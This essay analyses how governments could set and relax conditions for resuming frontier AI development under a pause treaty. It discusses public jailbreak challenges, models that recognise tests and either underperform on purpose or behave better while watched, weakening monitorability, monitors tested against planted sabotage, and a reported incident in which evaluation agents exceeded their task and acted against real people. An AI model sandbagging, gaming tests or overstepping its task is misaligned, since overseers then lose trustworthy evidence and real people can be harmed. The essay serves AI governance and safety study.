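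Three thousand hours of testing is very little compared with ordinary use. If a product has a million users a day and one in a thousand spends an hour trying to get past the safeguards, they will match the testers' total in three days. If relaxing the moratorium depends on a model withstanding attacks, the test should therefore include a long public challenge with large prizes. The company should not be able to choose the questions, or to pass with a model that is safe because it refuses to answer anything difficult. Even then, the result would mainly concern misuse and would show much less about what the model might do on its own initiative.

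Another of Finke's options, aimed at that second danger, would require developers to explain a model's outputs completely, in concepts people can understand. Most researchers who study the insides of models are working towards something like this, but they have not agreed on how to tell when an explanation is complete.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence

Nearly all these conditions rely on tests at some point, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains how this can make two kinds of test unreliable. A model may hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests of what it can do, and it may act more honestly or obediently in tests of how it tends to behave than it would in actual use.

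Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose inspectors think a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes one time in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test four times in five, and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass 82% of the time, and a pass will lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to 45%, so the inspectors will learn almost nothing from it. They would still learn a lot from a failure, since a model seldom has a reason to seem more dangerous than it is.

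Inspectors could rely less on tests if they could watch models at work. One common method uses a second AI model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has been checking how reliable such monitoring is. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, had warned that safety increasingly depends on overseeing models before, during and after use.

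If this trend continues, a regulator will have less reason to trust a good result in 2028 than the same result today. A treaty could therefore make oversight a separate condition. Before governments raised the cap, developers would have to show that their monitors caught nearly all of the sabotage that inspectors had secretly planted in ordinary work. This would be better evidence than an exam, though a model might recognise the planted cases too.

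One benefit of a pause is that the people who evaluate frontier models could catch up on the existing ones if no stronger models arrived for a year. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are putting these evaluators under pressure.

### Too strict or too loose

Conditions for resuming development might be so strict that they are never met, or so loose that development resumes too early. People who worry that it would never resume often cite funding. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on huge investment, and that investors who lose confidence will not easily come back. On this view, a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress.

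Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is so valuable. This is a good answer to wolajacy, since cheaper chips would eventually make up for lost investment. It is less convincing if resuming requires something like proof of safety, because people could want AI very much and still be unable to prove it safe. They could change the requirement, but under a treaty like that of Scher and colleagues, one country could block the change.

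Loose conditions for resuming are risky because developers can reapply after a rejection. Suppose a board reviews an unsafe design once a year and has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it each time. Over ten years, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 40%, and it would be higher if more companies submitted unsafe designs. A stricter board with a 0.5% chance of error would bring the 40% down to about 5%. But if that board also rejected nine out of ten safe designs, a safe design would need ten annual reviews on average to be approved.

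Governments may also want to resume without any evidence of safety, because the pause is failing. Lifland (2026) sets out such a plan for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against that of ending the treaty.

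The evidence for this kind of resumption is about rivals rather than AI models, and governments can exaggerate it. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a large Soviet missile lead that did not exist. A treaty that allowed withdrawal on these grounds should at least require the withdrawing government to show other members its evidence.

### Loosening in stages

Governments could avoid choosing between strict and loose conditions by raising the cap a little at a time. Each step would only require evidence about a slightly larger model, and governments could ask for more evidence as models became more powerful. PauseAI similarly wants particular training runs approved during a pause so that researchers can learn from bigger systems.

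Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 operations, the limit in the treaty of Scher and colleagues, and may triple every six months. Raising it past 10^26 would take five steps and at least two and a half years. At each step, developers would train a model in an isolated data centre, inspectors would watch it operate, and governments would decide whether to continue.

The steps would be larger than they look because training methods keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, tripling the cap every six months has the effect of a fivefold increase. To stop progress after a bad result, governments would have to lower the cap, unless they also restricted research.

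AISI has tried a small version of this on its own work. In one of its hacking tests, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the three changes AISI promised to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. By 1 October, AISI had made all three and could resume most of its testing, though it still had more security work to do.

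It could move this quickly because it knew what had gone wrong, could meet its conditions through its own work, and judged for itself whether it had met them. A company that wanted to train a much stronger model would not know beforehand what would go wrong, and governments should not let it judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

Staged relaxation works only if governments can tighten the limits again. Under an ordinary treaty, the country that gained most from the last step could veto a step back. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this by restoring UN sanctions automatically if one of the main parties complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. An AI treaty could similarly return the cap to its previous level after six months unless members voted to keep the new one. A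 veto of the new cap would then restore the stricter one.

Some steps cannot be reversed, because lowering the cap would not recall a downloaded model or make engineers forget a better method. In the early stages, developers should keep each new model inside a monitored data centre until governments approve the next step.

### Five years, and experts who split 60 to 40

Finke recommends that governments set limits on AI first and write the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI is moving too fast for the limits to wait. This adapts the model of the ozone treaties, in which the limits came second. Governments agreed in the Vienna Convention of 1985 to study the ozone layer without restricting anything, and they agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

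The agreement would last five years. In that time, a new organisation would draft conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval. If governments could not agree on its draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough.

Under Finke's proposal, any member could leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. If members detected the construction after one month and gave notice at once, they would be free to exceed the cap one month after the outsider could start training. Scher and colleagues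 would require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. These terms make leaving much less attractive, but they may also make governments less willing to join.

Suppose the agreement starts in January 2028. By the end of 2032 the organisation has drafted its conditions and consulted 100 experts. Sixty think that a developer who meets the conditions can safely train a larger model, and 40 do not. The American government sides with the 60 and the Chinese government with the 40.

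Finke leaves the decision to governments, so the experts' majority does not settle it. The two governments cannot agree on the conditions. They could extend the agreement by two years, but both would have to consent and the United States wants to move on, so the agreement and its cap end. No conditions then apply, although American companies had been willing to accept them and China had wanted stricter ones. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the same split would leave the halt in place, because China could refuse to amend the treaty.

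Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members could be enough. This would help if a small country objected, but would hardly help if China did. A better default would be to keep the cap unchanged, or raise it by one small step, until governments agreed on something else.

Governments should also ask how likely the 60 and the 40 think it is that the next model will cause a catastrophe. Suppose the 60 put the chance at 0.1%. The average across all 100 is about 0.9% if the other 40 put it at 2%, and about 8% if they put it at 20%, though the vote count is the same in both cases.

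The two-year extension is worth having if the 40 can name something that would change their minds. They might want to see monitors catch planted sabotage by a model three times larger than any so far, and researchers could try that test within a year. But if they object to any company or country having a superintelligence, no experiment will persuade them, and the experts will be just as divided when the extension runs out at the end of 2034. Finke's plan does not provide for another extension.
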